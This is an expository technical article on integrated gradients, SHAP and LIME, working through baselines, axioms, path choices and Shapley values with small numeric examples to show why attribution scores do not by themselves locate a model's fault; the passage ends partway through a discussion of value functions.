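# Integrated gradients, SHAP and LIME, and how far they can locate the cause of a model's failure

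## What an attribution is, and why a contribution is not a fault

Feature attribution methods divide a machine learning model's output among the elements of its input. For a single prediction, a method gives each element a number that measures how far that element pushed the output up or down. Integrated gradients, SHAP and LIME are three of the best-known methods.

Many people use these methods because a model has gone wrong. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project that involved explaining a model. Of these, 70.6% had used feature attribution and 52.9% wanted to debug a model, but 44.1% did not know how to check whether an explanation was good. The sample is small, and people who liked the tools may have been more likely to reply. Part of the difficulty is inherent in the task, because someone debugging a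 model needs to find a fault and attribution measures contribution. Even in a system simple enough to work out by hand, the contributions can fail completely to show where the fault is.

### Features, scores and baselines

A trained model is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns a score, such as the probability that a photograph shows a dog. Each number is a feature, which might be the brightness of one pixel, one field of a loan application, or the reading of one sensor at one moment.

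The simplest way to test what a feature does is to change it slightly and see how the score changes. The gradient gives the slope of the score with respect to each feature, with the others held fixed. In a linear model this slope is the feature's coefficient, and practitioners have long debugged such models by multiplying coefficients by feature values. A feature with coefficient 2 and value 5 accounts for 10 points of the score. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), who introduced integrated gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, treat the gradient as the natural counterpart of the coefficient in a deep network. But a deep network's score curves and flattens, so its slope at one point describes only small changes around that point, while an attribution has to account for much larger ones.

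An attribution method therefore needs a baseline, which is a reference input, or a set of them, against which it measures contributions. Sundararajan and colleagues justify the baseline on the grounds that when people blame a cause, they implicitly compare what happened with a case where the cause is absent. For image recognition they suggest an all-black picture. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), lists other common choices, including the average of the data, a real training example and a blurred copy of the image. Whichever baseline the user picks, most methods of this kind divide up the same quantity, the model's output at the actual input minus its output at the baseline.

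The choice of baseline determines which comparison an attribution explains. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, looked at a model of loan defaults that gave a high-income applicant a risk score of 0.28, high enough for a rejection. Measured against all applicants, the person's credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each received an attribution of 0.00. Measured only against applicants whom the model accepted, the same three features received 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. (The number of recently opened accounts received the largest attribution both times.) Both lists are correct. The first explains why this applicant scored worse than the average applicant, and the second explains why they scored worse than the people who got loans. People explain events in a similar way. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) cites a review by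 Miller, who found that people explain an event by contrast with another that did not happen: "Why P rather than Q?"

### Three questions about a failure

When a model fails, it is easy to run together three questions that need different evidence.

One question is which inputs moved the output, and feature attribution addresses it directly. Another is which internal parts carried the effect. Component attribution addresses this by scoring parts inside one neural network, such as a neuron, a convolution filter (a small pattern detector that the network slides across an image) or an attention head (a unit that moves information between positions in a text). The two kinds of attribution score different things, but *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that they use the same techniques: perturbing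 things, taking gradients and fitting linear approximations.

Although the methods share techniques, their results are not interchangeable. Integrated gradients, for instance, meets a requirement that two networks with the same output for every input must receive the same feature attributions, even if they are built differently. This requirement is sensible for studying inputs, but it means the scores carry no information about a network's internal structure.

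The remaining question is which part is at fault. Engineers who build dependable computer systems have a settled vocabulary for this, which Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues set out in 2004 in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers deviates from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. All three definitions therefore depend on what counts as correct service. For diagnosing models, a workable definition of a fault is a part's departure from what it should do, where correcting the departure would remove the failure or make it less likely. The part may be a feature (such as a broken sensor's reading), a component, or a module (a separate model, program or agent within a larger system).

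An attribution formula takes a function, an input and a baseline. It contains no right answer or other standard for what a part should do. That standard usually comes from the person reading the scores. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME, explained a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME gave high weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". A reader sees at once that something is wrong, because message headers have nothing to do with religion. But the scores were fine as a description of the model. "Posting" was a strong clue in the training set, where 99% of the messages containing it belonged to "Atheism".

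### A false alarm

Suppose two modules, A and B, each output a number, and an alarm sounds when the sum is above 11. A outputs 3 and B outputs 9, so the sum is 12 and the alarm sounds. B's output is right, but A has a bug and should have output 1. The sum should have been 10, so the alarm is false.

Suppose also that A usually outputs 1 and B usually outputs 6. The contributions to the sum then depend on what one measures them against:

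| Baseline | Contribution of A | Contribution of B | Total to divide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero (A = 0, B = 0) | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| Usual outputs (A = 1, B = 6) | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Correct outputs (A = 1, B = 9) | 2 | 0 | 2 |

With zero as the baseline, B looks three times as responsible as A. With usual behaviour as the baseline, B still has the larger share because its behaviour that day is unusual, though legitimate. The whole excess is attributed to A only when the baseline is correct behaviour. The arithmetic is correct in every row, but an engineer who relied on either of the first two would look in the wrong module.

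The last row, however, requires someone to know what each module should have output. Knowing only that the alarm was false is not enough, because a B that ran too high would have produced the same false alarm. *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (Reiter, 1987) is the classic treatment of this problem. Its method starts from a description of how every part behaves when it works, and looks for the smallest sets of parts whose malfunction would explain the observations. Reiter's example is a circuit of five logic gates that adds three binary digits. Given the inputs 1, 0 and 1, it returns two wrong output digits. Even with a perfect specification of every gate, there are three possible diagnoses: one particular gate failed alone, or either of two pairs of gates failed together. Telling them apart takes further measurements, such as probing a wire inside the circuit.

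Few people have a specification that complete for a machine-learning system, so researchers often use a record of normal behaviour instead. This works better when it takes each part's inputs into account. *Causal structure based root cause analysis of outliers* (Janzing, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2019) gives a small example. X normally varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and Y equals X plus random noise of the same size. If X is 2 and the noise is 1, Y is 3. Y is then more extreme than X, at about 2.1 of its own standard deviations from zero compared with 2 for X. But Y is not unusual given X, since noise of 1 or more occurs about 16% of the time, so X explains most of the anomaly. Janzing and colleagues therefore score each part by how surprising its value is given its inputs, and divide the final anomaly among the parts with Shapley values, the rule from game theory that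 underlies SHAP. *Score-based Integrated Gradient for Root Cause Explanations of Outliers* (2026) describes using integrated gradients for the same purpose, with a baseline drawn from the noise seen in normal operation.

In both cases the baseline supplies the standard, which is one of normality. In the alarm example, a record of B's usual outputs would count against B unless it also showed that B's inputs that day justified a 9.

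### Removing a part and correcting a part

An attribution score is a calculation about a system, and the obvious way to check it is to change the system and see what happens. The most direct way to do this is ablation, which means disabling or replacing a part and measuring how the output changes. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) traces this reasoning to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares a case where a factor is present with one that differs only in its absence. The paper also shows that 26 existing explanation methods, including SHAP and LIME, work by simulating the removal of features, so ablation is a less independent check on them than it may seem.

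Ablation can also give misleading results. Replacing part of an image with grey produces a picture unlike anything in the training data, and Sundararajan and colleagues point out that the score may drop for that reason alone. Ablation can also miss causes that back each other up. If A and B had each output 12, removing either one would leave a sum of 12 and the alarm would still sound, so ablating them one at a time would suggest that neither mattered. Philosophers know this as a flaw in the plain counterfactual test, which counts one event as a cause of another only if the second would not have happened without the first. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2013) retells a case in which Paula poisons Victoria's tea, but Sharon shoots Victoria before the poison works. The shot killed Victoria, even though she would have died without it.

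For the original false alarm, ablation correctly shows that both modules were necessary, but this doesn't help locate the fault. Setting A to zero lowers the sum to 9, setting B to zero lowers it to 3, and either change stops the alarm.

Halpern and Hitchcock discuss an experiment with this structure. A receptionist keeps pens on a desk. Administrative assistants may take them and professors may not. One morning a professor and an assistant each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left to write down an important message. If either of them had left the pens alone, there would have been no problem. People who read the story nonetheless agreed that the professor caused the problem (2.2 on a scale from −3 to 3) and disagreed that the assistant did (−1.2). A replication found a smaller gap in the same direction. When the story allowed professors to take pens too, the assistant's rating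 was slightly higher than the professor's (3.53 against 3.0 on a scale from 1 to 7). The causal facts were the same in both versions, so the rule must have made the difference. Halpern and Hitchcock's formal account therefore separates a causal model, which covers what would happen under each intervention, from a ranking of what is normal or proper.

A counterfactual test for faults replaces a part's output with the output it should have given, rather than deleting it, and then reruns the system. If A is set to its correct value of 1, the sum is 10 and the alarm stays silent. Setting B to its correct value of 9 changes nothing, so the test identifies A as the faulty part.

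The replacement has to be the correct value, not just any value that makes the failure go away. *HPFA* (2026), a method for finding mistakes in the reasoning of language models, defines the root cause as the earliest step whose replacement can recover a correct final answer. That is a practical rule when nobody has written down what each step should be. But swapping B's 9 for a 7 would also silence the alarm, and if B ran before A, B would be the root cause under this rule. A repair that works is good evidence that a part had influence, but showing that the part was wrong requires other evidence.

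*CARE* (2026) describes a system for diagnosing failures in AI customer-service agents. After a confirmed failure, the system replays the case where it can, varying the model, the written instructions and the tools independently. If the replay cannot isolate a cause, the case keeps the label "unknown" or "multi-cause". If the model is responsible, the system bases its diagnosis on the operating procedure in force at the time, so the same action can be right under one procedure and a fault under another.

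### Which methods rest on axioms

Integrated gradients and SHAP both start from axioms, properties that their designers think any fair division should have. For integrated gradients, these include completeness, which requires the attributions to add up to the model's output minus its output at the baseline. SHAP uses the Shapley value, the only rule that satisfies a certain four axioms. One of the four requires that two players who always contribute equally receive equal shares.

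LIME fits a simple model to the complicated one around a single prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues justify it by local fidelity, meaning that the simple model should behave like the complicated one near that prediction. Users can measure how good the fit is in a given case, but no theorem shows that LIME's answer is the only acceptable one.

Satisfying axioms does not by itself make integrated gradients and SHAP safer than LIME for diagnosis. The axioms govern how a method divides a total once someone has chosen the baseline, and Merrick and Taly conclude that they do not guarantee a relevant explanation. The alarm is an example of this even when the methods agree. Because the alarm adds its inputs, integrated gradients and SHAP both return 3 for A and 9 for B when the baseline is zero, and so does LIME if it switches a module off by setting its output to zero.

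## Integrated gradients

The false alarm in the previous section was easy to divide among the inputs because the alarm just added them together. Neural networks rarely work that way. Sundararajan and colleagues designed integrated gradients for functions that bend and flatten, where the slope at the input can badly misstate how much a feature contributed.

### Why the gradient at the input is not enough

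Their example is a network with a single feature: f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). ReLU (rectified linear unit), a common building block of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. So f(x) equals x until x reaches 1, and stays at 1 for all larger x.

When x increases from a baseline of 0 to an input of 2, the output rises from 0 to 1. Since x is the only feature, it must account for the whole increase. But the function is flat at x = 2, so the gradient there is 0, and multiplying it by the feature value gives an attribution of 2 × 0 = 0.

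A classifier's score for "dog" may reach its maximum while a photograph is still quite dim, and brightening it further then barely changes the score. Researchers call this saturation. The gradient at full brightness is close to zero, even for the pixels that produced the score.

Integrated gradients avoids the problem by using the slopes all the way from the baseline to the input. With a black image as the baseline, this means brightening the picture gradually and taking the gradient at each stage. For feature i, with model F, input x and baseline x′, the attribution is:

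IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. A feature's attribution is the change in its value multiplied by the average slope of the model's output with respect to that feature along the path. In the example, x changes by 2. The slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half, so the average is 0.5 and the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1.

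### The axioms and the reasons for them

Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they could not find an experiment that separated faults in an attribution method from faults in the model or side effects of altering the data. They settled on six requirements.

Sensitivity (a), which covers the case above, requires that if the input and baseline differ in only one feature and produce different outputs, that feature receives a nonzero attribution. Plain gradients fail this test. Sensitivity (b), also called "dummy", requires that a feature with no effect on the function receives zero attribution.

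Implementation invariance requires that networks computing the same function receive the same attributions. A network often has more parameters than it needs, so training can reach different parameter settings that compute the same function, and it would be odd if the explanation depended on which one it reached. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass the score backwards through the layers, break this rule. They replace gradients with finite differences, for which the chain rule does not generally hold.

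A mistake in a network's design can still show up in the attributions if it affects the output. Sundararajan and colleagues examined a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a given target, such as a protein. Several atoms in one molecule received identical attributions even though they were bonded to different atoms. This looked wrong, so they inspected the architecture and found that it did not fully combine the features of atoms with those of atom pairs. As a result, atoms of the same type with the same numbers of bonds contributed identically. The attributions showed that something was wrong, but finding the fault took some knowledge of chemistry and an inspection of the network.

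Linearity requires that if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs. Symmetry preservation applies when swapping two features never changes the model's output, as with x₁ and x₂ in a model that depends only on their sum. If the two features also have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they must receive equal attributions.

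The last axiom is completeness, which requires the attributions to sum to F(x) − F(x′). It matters most when people use the score as a number, as an insurer does when a model estimates a premium. Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Let g(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the model's output at point α on the path from x′ to x. By the chain rule, the derivative of g is the sum over all features of (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∂F/∂xᵢ. Integrating that sum from 0 to 1 gives the total of the attributions, and because the sum is the derivative of g, the same integral equals g(1) − g(0), which is F(x) − F(x′).

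The original proof of completeness needs slightly stronger assumptions. ReLU networks have kinks where no gradient exists, and the 2017 paper assumed only that the function is continuous and has a gradient almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point out that this is not enough. Cantor's staircase, for example, is continuous and climbs from 0 to 1, but its slope is zero almost everywhere, so integrating the slope gives 0. They prove completeness for functions whose output changes by at most a fixed multiple of any change in the input, provided that the gradient exists at almost every point of the path. Common networks meet the first condition but can fail the second. The function max(x₁, x₂) has a kink at every point on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so integrated gradients is undefined along that line.

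### Computing it, and checking the result

In practice a program replaces the integral with a sum over m steps:

IGᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × (1/m) × Σₖ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), for k = 1 to m

The program computes the gradient at m evenly spaced points, averages the results and multiplies the average by the distance moved. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually approximate the integral to within 5%, although a translation model needed 100 to 1,000.

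The function f = x₁ × x₂ shows how the error arises. Let the baseline be (0, 0) and the input (2, 3), so that the output rises from 0 to 6. The slope for x₁ is the current value of x₂, which is 3α, and its average along the path is 1.5. The exact attribution to x₁ is therefore 2 × 1.5 = 3, and the same reasoning gives 3 × 1 = 3 for x₂. Four steps give different answers depending on where in each step the program takes the gradient:

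| Points used | Values of α | x₁ | x₂ | Sum | Gap from 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right endpoints | 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 7.5 | +1.5 |
| Left endpoints | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 4.5 | −1.5 |
| Midpoints | 0.125, 0.375, 0.625, 0.875 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |

Completeness lets someone who doesn't know the exact answer detect the error. The attributions should add up to 6, so a sum of 7.5 means that the program needs more steps. With right endpoints and m steps, the gap in this example is 6/m, so 20 steps reduce it to 0.3, or 5% of the correct total.

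*Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) gives a general bound on this gap of L × d² / (2m), where L is the limit on how quickly the gradient can change, d is the distance from baseline to input, and m is the number of steps. In the example, L is 1 and d² is 13, so the bound for four steps is 1.625, just above the actual gap of 1.5. Midpoints are exact here because the gradient changes at a steady rate. For smooth functions in general, the midpoint error shrinks with the square of the number of steps. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) notes that midpoints need no more gradient evaluations than left endpoints.

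A gap of zero does not guarantee accurate attributions, because errors can cancel. For x₁² − x₂² between (0, 0) and (1, 1), the exact attributions are 1 and −1. Four right-endpoint steps give 1.25 and −1.25. Each is off by 0.25, but they still add up to the correct total of 0.

### Other paths, and whether the straight line is special

The derivation of completeness works just as well if the route from baseline to input is curved. Any such route defines a path method, and different routes can give very different attributions. For x₁ × x₂, Lerma and Lucas offer a helpful picture: draw the path inside a rectangle with the baseline and the input at opposite corners. The area under the path is the attribution to x₁, and the area above it is the attribution to x₂. In the example the rectangle has an area of 6 and the diagonal splits it into 3 and 3. A path that changes x₁ first and x₂ afterwards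 runs along the bottom and up the side, which gives x₁ nothing and x₂ all 6. Reversing the order reverses the result. (Averaging over every possible order gives the Shapley value, the subject of the next section.)

The straight line therefore needs a justification, which Sundararajan and colleagues gave in two steps. First, they used a theorem that the economist Eric Friedman published in 2004 about sharing a project's cost among its users to conclude that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, sensitivity (b), linearity and completeness. They then argued that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry. Later work found counterexamples to both claims.

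Lerma and Lucas refuted the claim that only the straight-line method satisfies the symmetry axiom. The axiom applies only when two features have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, so a method can follow a straight line in those cases and a curve in all others. Lerma and Lucas gave a formula for such a path. With the input (2, 3), the two values differ, so the path curves and the attributions are about 3.17 and 2.83. They call their construction artificial and see no reason to give up straight lines.

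Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, found the flaw in the other step. Friedman's theorem assumes that higher demand never lowers the total cost, so nobody's share is negative. A network's output can fall as a feature rises, so negative attributions must be allowed, and this also allows paths that double back. Consider a path for x₁ × x₂ that first makes a full circuit of the rectangle, along the bottom, up the right side, back along the top and down the left. It then follows the bottom and right edges to the input. This path gives x₁ an attribution of −6 and x₂ an attribution of 12. The sum is still 6 and the path satisfies all four axioms, but x₁'s attribution is negative even though raising x₁ never lowers the output. No mixture of paths that only move forwards could produce this result. Paths that double back also have practical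 uses, since they can arise when researchers apply the method to hidden units.

Lundstrom and colleagues excluded them by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. Under this axiom, no feature may receive a negative attribution if moving features from their baseline values towards their input values never lowers the output. The methods that satisfy this axiom as well as completeness, linearity and sensitivity (b) are exactly the averages over forward-moving paths.

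Singling out the straight line takes more. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, proved several versions:

| Starting point | What must be added to leave only integrated gradients |
|---|---|
| Methods that follow one forward-moving path | Symmetry preservation and affine scale invariance |
| Completeness, linearity and non-decreasing positivity | Affine scale invariance and proportionality |
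| Completeness, linearity and sensitivity (b) | Symmetric monotonicity (for ReLU networks, also non-decreasing positivity, or a version of the axiom that allows for kinks) |
| Smooth (analytic) functions | A rule for dividing products of powers, and continuity |

Affine scale invariance means that a change of units, such as converting a temperature from Fahrenheit to Celsius, must not change a feature's attribution. This closes the loophole that Lerma and Lucas found, because a change of units can turn the baseline into all zeros and the input into all ones. Symmetry then forces the path between them to be a straight line.

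Proportionality requires that if the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, each feature's attribution is proportional to its value. The idea comes from investment, where investors divide a return in proportion to what they put in. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that it seems at first more natural for investors than for features. Symmetric monotonicity requires that if the slope for one feature is nowhere greater than the slope for another, the first feature must not receive a larger attribution per unit of change.

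The rule for products gives each feature credit in proportion to how often it occurs as a factor. For example, if the function is x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ and both features move from 0 to 2, x₁ receives 100/101 of the total. The rule extends by continuity from polynomials to the smooth functions they approximate.

These theorems make integrated gradients a good choice for people who want the added axioms in their application, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that any single attribution method is best for everything.

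### What a single baseline leaves out

None of these theorems determines which baseline to use, and the choice changes the attributions even for x₁ × x₂. The attributions are 3 and 3 with a baseline of (0, 0), 2 and 3 with (1, 1), and 0 and 6 with (2, 0). All three pairs satisfy completeness. The second pair adds up to 5 because the output at (1, 1) is already 1.

In the last case x₁ receives no attribution because it has the same value in the baseline and the input, so the factor (xᵢ − xᵢ′) is zero. For the same reason, a black baseline gives every black pixel zero attribution, and a white baseline does this to white pixels. Lundstrom and colleagues give the example of a model that identifies a blackbird. With a black baseline, the bird's black pixels receive zero attribution however much the prediction depends on them. This is a serious problem when looking for faults, because a dead sensor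 that reports 0 would receive no attribution against an all-zero baseline, even if the missing reading caused the failure.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that scores close to zero and contains no signal. They warn that a low score alone is not enough, because someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope so that it scores zero for "elephant", and the attributions would then partly reflect that photograph. For text models, they replace each word's numerical representation with a vector of zeros. This is not a valid input, but training tends to give unimportant words small vectors, so a zero vector can reasonably represent an unimportant word.

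For models of physical systems, a common baseline is the system's average state, but *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) points out that this state may never occur. Even the straight line between two realistic states can pass through impossible ones, where a model trained on real data may give strange outputs.

No general rule has emerged for images either. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, tried twelve baselines on two image models, using their own variant of integrated gradients. With plain-colour baselines, the attributions overlapped the pictured object by nearly the same amount as with black. A baseline of Gaussian noise left the overlap almost unchanged on one model and cut it by three quarters on the other.

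### Averaging over baselines

Sarpong and Commey sort the main variants of integrated gradients by whether they change the baseline, the path or both. The simplest change is to average the results from a black and a white baseline. Expected gradients, which Erion and colleagues published in 2021, averages over baselines drawn from the training images, so a pixel automatically receives zero attribution only if it matches all of them. Lundstrom and colleagues show that the method still satisfies a form of completeness, in which the attributions add up to the output at the input minus the average output over the baselines. Weighted integrated gradients, from 2025, gives more weight to baselines that score better on a measure of suitability.

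In *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026) draw their baselines from the straight line between the original baseline and the input. They prove that averaging over these baselines is equivalent to following the line once and weighting each gradient, a technique two of them introduced in 2025. The method therefore takes no more computation than ordinary integrated gradients. If the baselines are spread evenly, the weight is α, which rises from 0 at the original baseline to 1 at the input. When random noise disturbs the gradients, the variance of the attributions falls to a third of the ordinary method's, and simulations on three small functions gave ratios of 0.33 to 0.34.

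But the signal shrinks too. For a linear function, every attribution halves, while the standard deviation of the noise falls only to 58% of its former level, so the noise is larger relative to the signal. Attributions shrink even more when the function saturates. For 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the attribution drops from 1 to 0.25, because the output rises near the baseline, where the weights are smallest.

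*FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) does not use a baseline image. It defines the absence of evidence as a prediction that gives every class the same probability. The algorithm changes the input in small steps to move the model's prediction towards equal probabilities, and integrates the gradients along the resulting sequence of images. Across six models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the clearest improvement was on Magnitude Aligned Scoring, a metric that considers the size of the attributions as well as their order. The method was only competitive on other standard metrics.

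### Changing the path

A straight-line path from a black baseline to the input image introduces all detail at the same rate, including both a dog's outline and the texture of its fur. Networks can respond erratically to fine detail, and the accumulated gradients then produce speckled attribution maps. Once the output has saturated, the remaining steps along the path add mostly noise.

*Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) chooses its path adaptively, first moving the pixels with the smallest gradients. Because this path depends on the model, the method can violate linearity, meaning that the attributions for an average of two models may differ from the average of their attributions. Blur integrated gradients starts from a blurred copy of the image and sharpens it. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses singular value decomposition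 to split the difference between the baseline and the image into layers, then adds the layers that account for the most difference first. Its path depends only on the image and the baseline.

Kim and colleagues compared these paths on ImageNet with a score called DiffID, where higher is better. It measures how quickly the model's confidence rises as pixels are added in order of attribution, minus the confidence that remains as they are removed.

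| Path | ResNet18 | VGG16 | InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.159 | 0.240 | 0.192 |
| Guided | 0.251 | 0.281 | 0.303 |
| Blur | 0.312 | 0.326 | 0.347 |
| Spectral | 0.342 | 0.374 | 0.378 |

The spectral path took about 16% longer to compute than the straight line. With ResNet18, the blur path scored higher than the spectral path on photographs of both pets and flowers. In a small trial on text, the spectral method approached the performance of ordinary integrated gradients only when its settings made the path almost straight. Kim and colleagues also stress that although their path is optimal for reconstructing the image, this does not prove that the attributions are faithful to the model.

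Myana and colleagues keep the straight line but divide the change in output at each step among the pixels using weights proportional to exp(gᵢ²/τ), where gᵢ is the pixel's gradient and τ controls how even the weights are. In tests of whether the top-ranked pixels matter to the model, the method was 0.44% ahead of the next best on ImageNet and 0.40% behind on pet photographs, so it made essentially no difference on these tests. Its attributions matched the location of the object about 24% better on average and were about 47 times as stable under small random changes to the image.

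Some of that stability arises because the method spreads the total over many pixels, which makes each attribution small. On ResNet101, an absolute measure of instability fell from 0.69 for ordinary integrated gradients to 0.00009, while a measure that adjusts for the size of the attributions fell from 30.3 to 1.07. The formula has no (xᵢ − xᵢ′) factor, so black pixels can receive a nonzero score against a black baseline. But the weights never reach zero, so a pixel with no effect on the model can also receive a nonzero score, which violates sensitivity (b).

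## Shapley values and SHAP

Integrated gradients moves every feature from the baseline to the input at the same time. The Shapley value instead switches features from baseline to input one at a time and averages each feature's effect on the output over every possible order. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the people who took part. SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) applies the same rule to a model's features.

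### Dividing a payoff among players

Shapley considered a game in which any group of players can cooperate. A function v gives the payoff v(S) that a group S could earn by itself, and the empty group earns nothing. The problem is how to divide the full group's payoff among the players. A player's marginal contribution to a group is how much the payoff rises when the player joins, which usually depends on who is already in the group.

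Suppose the players arrive one by one in a random order, and each receives their marginal contribution on arrival. A player's Shapley value is the average of what they receive over all n! orders of n players. As a sum over the groups S that player i could join, it is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here |S| is the number of players in S, and the fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before player i. With three players, the fraction is 1/3 if player i arrives first, 1/6 if player i arrives second, after one particular player, and 1/3 if player i arrives last.

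This is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the payoff of the full group.
- Symmetry: two players who contribute equally to every group receive equal shares.
- Null player (or dummy): a player who adds nothing to any group receives nothing.
- Additivity: if the players play two games, their shares of the combined payoff are the sums of their shares in each.

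Shapley's own list had three axioms, because, as the Encyclopedia of Mathematics records, his version of efficiency also covers null players.

The two-module alarm from the first section shows what averaging over orders adds. Let the payoff be 1 if the alarm sounds and 0 if it stays silent, and let an absent module output zero. If A and B each output 12, whichever is added first sets off the alarm, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. Ablating them one at a time would have given both a score of zero. In the original false alarm, A outputs 3 and B outputs 9, and the alarm sounds only when both are present. Whichever is added second now sets it off, so each again has a Shapley value of 1/2. The Shapley value therefore detects redundant causes, but it gives the same scores whether either module was sufficient or both were necessary. The equal scores also don't identify A as the module with the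 bug.

### From players to features

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP by treating an explanation as a small model of its own. It starts from a constant and adds φᵢ for each feature that is present. They asked for three properties:

- Local accuracy: with every feature present, the sum equals the model's output. This is completeness under another name.
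- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the input being explained receives zero.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature's marginal contribution rises or stays the same in every group, its attribution must not fall.

Lundberg and Lee concluded that only the Shapley value has all three properties, and that symmetry was redundant. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) shows that symmetry is not redundant, using the function x₁x₂x₃ with every feature equal to 1 in the input and almost always 0 in the data. A method that always adds the features in the same order has all three properties, but it gives nearly all the credit to the last feature, while the Shapley value gives each feature a third. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (van Batenburg, 2025) gives another counterexample and a full proof that the theorem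 holds once symmetry is also required.

### One function, two fair divisions

Sundararajan and colleagues compared the Shapley value with integrated gradients on min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers. The baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3), so the output rises from 0 to 1.

If x₁ switches first, the inputs become (1, 0) and the minimum is still 0. Switching x₂ then raises it to 1, so x₂ gets all the credit. In the opposite order x₁ gets all the credit, and averaging the two orders gives Shapley values of 1/2 each. Integrated gradients follows the line (α, 3α), on which x₁ is always the smaller number, so the slope is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. The attributions are therefore 1 and 0.

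Both methods satisfy completeness, linearity, the null-player axiom and symmetry, but their symmetry axioms differ. For integrated gradients, the axiom requires equal shares only if swapping the two features never changes the function's output and the features have equal values. Swapping them never changes their minimum, but their values here are 1 and 3, so the axiom doesn't apply. Shapley's axiom applies to the game rather than the function. In the game, each feature adds 0 if it arrives first and 1 if it arrives second, so the shares must be equal.

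Sundararajan and Najmi identify the extra axioms that separate the two methods. One is demand monotonicity, which requires that if raising a feature never lowers the output, a higher value of that feature in the input must not reduce its attribution. Integrated gradients violates this. If x₁ rises from 1 to 4 in the example, x₂ becomes the smaller number, and the attribution to x₁ drops from 1 to 0 even though the output rises to 3. The Shapley value of x₁ instead rises from 0.5 to 1.5.

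The Shapley value, in turn, violates proportionality, the investors' rule from the previous section. For (x₁ + x₂)³ between (0, 0) and (5, 1), integrated gradients divides the total of 216 into 180 and 36, in proportion to the feature values, whereas the Shapley values are 170 and 46. Apart from minor technical conditions, each method is the only one that satisfies its own list of axioms, so users have to decide which list they want.

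Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer to the minimum example "somewhat subjective". The purpose of the diagnosis can help decide between them. If the output of 1 is too low, x₁ is the bottleneck, because raising x₂ would not change the output, and integrated gradients identifies it. If the aim is to explain why the output is above zero, equal shares make sense because both features were necessary.

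Integrated gradients can be built from Shapley values by cutting each feature's change into many small steps and treating each step as a separate player. Sundararajan and Najmi explain that, for smooth functions, the Shapley values of a feature's steps add up to its integrated gradient as the steps shrink. The two methods therefore differ in which intermediate inputs they use. With a black baseline, integrated gradients runs the model on dimmer copies of a photograph, while the Shapley value runs it on copies with some pixels blacked out. For a linear model the two methods give the same result, as *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm* (2019) shows for a baseline of zero.

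### What it means for a feature to be absent

A player can stay out of a game, but a network that expects ten numbers has no output for seven of them. To use Shapley values, someone must choose a value function, the rule that gives the output when only some features are present. One early approach retrained the model on every subset of features, which explains a whole family of models rather than the one in use. The following three keep the model and fill in the missing values:

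| Value function | Output when only the features in S are present | Source of the missing values |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Output at one mixed input | One chosen baseline |
| Marginal (or interventional) | Average output over many mixed inputs | Examples drawn from the data, whatever the values of the features in S |
| Conditional (or observational) | Average output over matching cases | Only cases that share the actual values of the features in S |

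In the marginal and conditional versions, the attributions add up to the model's output minus its average output. The marginal version is the average of the baseline version over baselines drawn from the data.

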